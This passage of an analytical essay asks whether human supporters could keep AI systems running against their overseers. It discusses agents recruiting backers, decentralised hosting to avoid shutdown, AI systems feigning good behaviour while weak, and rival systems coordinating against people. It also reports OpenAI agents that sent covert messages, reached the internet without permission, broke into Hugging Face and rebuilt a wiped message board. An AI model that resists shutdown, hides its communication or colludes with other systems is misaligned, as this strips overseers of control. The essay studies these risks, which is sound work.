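Support that spreads by word of mouth dies out if people leave faster than others join. An agent that recruits for itself keeps thousands of supporters even then, because there is always somebody left to ask. In this example, the agent recruits 5% of the 9,000 people who don't yet support it in the first month, or 450 people, while word of mouth brings in about 50. To keep this up for years, the agent would need messages that still work on people who have already ignored them many times.

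Nobody has published recruitment and departure rates for any agent, so it is unclear which row or column is most realistic. The best hint comes from the charity experiment, in which the AI's effect on donors faded within months. Support won by a single conversation may therefore not last. Attachment may last longer, since some GPT-4o users were still protesting roughly six months after OpenAI first announced the model's removal.

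More supporters don't always give an agent more influence, since a thousand people who like its posts may give it less influence than one person who owns a data centre.

### Whether people can withdraw support in time

People have a way to stop an AI system that depends on them, so its dependence might be their best protection. Bengio and colleagues compare such a system to a predator, which can't hunt its prey to extinction because it needs the prey for food. An AI system that needs engineers to run its power station would have a similar reason to keep them alive and reasonably content.

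They don't find the comparison with predators and prey reassuring. Predators and prey live in different ways, but companies design AI systems to do what people do, so an invasive species that displaces a native one may be a closer comparison. A system that wanted to protect itself would also have a reason to end its dependence on people, and might keep to a mutually useful bargain only until it could manage without them.

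How well the protection works depends on which people withdraw. Suppose an agent costs $380 a month to run and 1,000 people each send it $5 a month. It would not run short of money until 925 of them had stopped. At the unfavourable rates in the formula, with 8% leaving and 5% joining each month, that would take about seven years, or longer if the agent had savings, whereas the company that rents it a server could stop it in minutes.

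A supporter who had doubts would also know that her $5 made no difference. She might keep paying out of habit, or because she didn't want to be the one who let the agent shut down. Nobody at the server company could say their choice made no difference, because the company can stop the agent by itself. The protection is therefore strongest where an agent depends on a few suppliers that are hard to replace, such as makers of advanced chips or power companies, and weakest for errands, accounts and small gifts.

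Supporters could make an AI system harder to shut down by hosting it in many places. If 40 supporters in 12 countries each rented servers in their own names, no single company or government could stop the system. But each site would need electricity and someone to replace failed machines, so the system would still depend on people, with that dependence spread across more of them.

Even the right person can act only after noticing a problem. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages they weren't supposed to send and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related failure in early July didn't realise how important this was. According to OpenAI, staff began stopping the test runs on July 19, the same day an alert pointed them to the activity and about seven weeks after the early signs. In the case of the test-network wallet, The Block reports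 that OpenAI didn't discover what the model had done on June 26 until September 25, three months later.

Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government, then rise up quickly once they see that others will join them. By this reasoning, AI systems that plan to act against people would behave well while they were weak, and people would give them more access as a result.

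Events in 2026 only partly fit that account. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't wait until they could win, and their behaviour led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. If many systems misbehave clumsily before any can do so skilfully, people will get several warnings. But those warnings will come from systems that get caught, so people will learn little from them about any that avoid detection.

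Warnings can also be wrong. IBTimes UK reports that after outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. A few more false alarms like this could make officials slower to respond to a real threat.

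People may also lose the ability to manage without AI. Oberman observes that people are free to ignore advice in a single exchange but may not remain so over a long relationship. The driver in his example could switch off the assistant but might then get lost. A firm that has dismissed its bookkeepers could cancel its accounting agent, but it would then have nobody to do the payroll.

In Oberman's model, capping how much of a person's behaviour can follow the AI's advice limits how much control that person can lose. Regularly wiping the interaction's memory can also remove the AI's incentive to build reliance, if the wipes come often enough. In his worked example, an AI rewarded for the user's approval gains from building reliance in sessions of 16 exchanges but not in sessions of 15. Neither precaution restores control the person has already lost.

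Real limits won't be so exact, and resets can fail. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service its agents were using to exchange messages, it erased their messages without realising what they were. Agents had set up a new message board by July 8.

For now, withdrawing support seems to work when one organisation runs the system and understands what the system is doing. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests and stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The premise is more plausible for a future system that runs in many places and that many firms depend on, because people would have to agree to stop it even though each would lose something by doing so.

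### Whether several supported systems outweigh human control

A world with many AI systems might be safer than a world with one. If rival companies, governments and groups of enthusiasts each support a different system, they have a reason to watch one another. A firm that discovered a competitor's agent hiding money would gladly report it. Karnofsky accepts that this balance of power is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI.

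Karnofsky thinks it fails if AI systems are willing to coordinate and have goals that people don't share. The contest is then between AI systems and people, and the outcome depends on the total number and resources of each. But his essay assumes that AI systems coordinate, without arguing for it. Whether rival systems could crowd people out without coordinating is a separate question.

Human support could let AI systems dominate if the resources behind them grew faster than everyone else's. Suppose three rival groups, each supporting its own AI system, start with 10% of an economy's wealth each, and everyone else has the remaining 70%. The groups' wealth grows by 10% a year and everyone else's by 2%.

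| Year | Each of the three groups | The three groups together | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 | 16% | 48% | 52% |
| 20 | 22% | 66% | 34% |
| 30 | 27% | 81% | 19% |

The rivals remain evenly matched throughout, but everyone else's share falls by almost three-quarters. The systems don't have to agree on anything for this to happen. Three systems bidding against each other for electricity would raise its price for Grace's bakery as surely as three that had made a pact.

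Rival AI systems could also push the law in the same direction without agreeing to. Bengio and colleagues expect that an AI system seeking power would favour more data centres and less regulation of AI. Each rival would benefit from both, so their supporters could vote for the same laws while competing over other things. Groups may also adopt AI mainly because their rivals have, as in the game between two rivals, and then find it hard to stop.

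In the example, everyone else's wealth grows by about 80% over the 30 years, but they lose relative power. This loss matters most when they disagree with the three groups over a law or a piece of land.

The example also doesn't show who controls the groups' wealth. If the human supporters still decide how it is used, the result is a very unequal society run by people who own AI systems. The systems dominate only if they gain effective control, perhaps because their owners approve every recommendation without reading it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this kind of change passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight.

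Coordination matters most once people try to take power back. Suppose that in year 20 a government decides one of the three systems is dangerous. If the other two groups help the government, it has 78% of the economy's wealth on its side against 22%, and it wins easily. If all three systems resist together, the government has only 34% against 66% and probably loses.

Rival systems could resist together only if they overcame their distrust of one another and their human supporters either went along with the deal or could not prevent it. A supporter who would gain from a rival system's shutdown is a serious obstacle to such a deal. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless think coordination could be easy for advanced AI systems, which can communicate quickly and may be able to inspect one another's workings. If two systems can each do better by cooperating against people's interests, they may do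 so even if no one programmed them to.

The breach of Hugging Face is the best available evidence that agents can cooperate when nobody asks them to. OpenAI had given the agents involved different tasks and intended them to work separately, but they pooled their discoveries and computing power, divided up the work and offered to help one another. OpenAI believes they learned this from other training in which it allows agents to collaborate. They weren't very well organised. One complained that others had ignored its requests to pause, and some adopted goals from others without checking whether they should.

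Most of these agents were copies of a single OpenAI model. They gave up little by helping another copy, and no human backer stood to lose if one of them succeeded. Three systems from different companies, whose supporters competed for the same money and votes, would have far less reason to help one another. This may not hold if all three systems use copies of the same model.

Human-controlled AI systems could help people resist a hostile alliance, so their resources should be counted on the human side. But Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers might have the advantage even when outnumbered. For example, an engineered virus could spread for months while people tested and manufactured a vaccine, even if a friendly AI system designed the vaccine quickly. An advantage in wealth or computing power would then protect people less than it appears to, because the weaker side could still do enormous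 damage.
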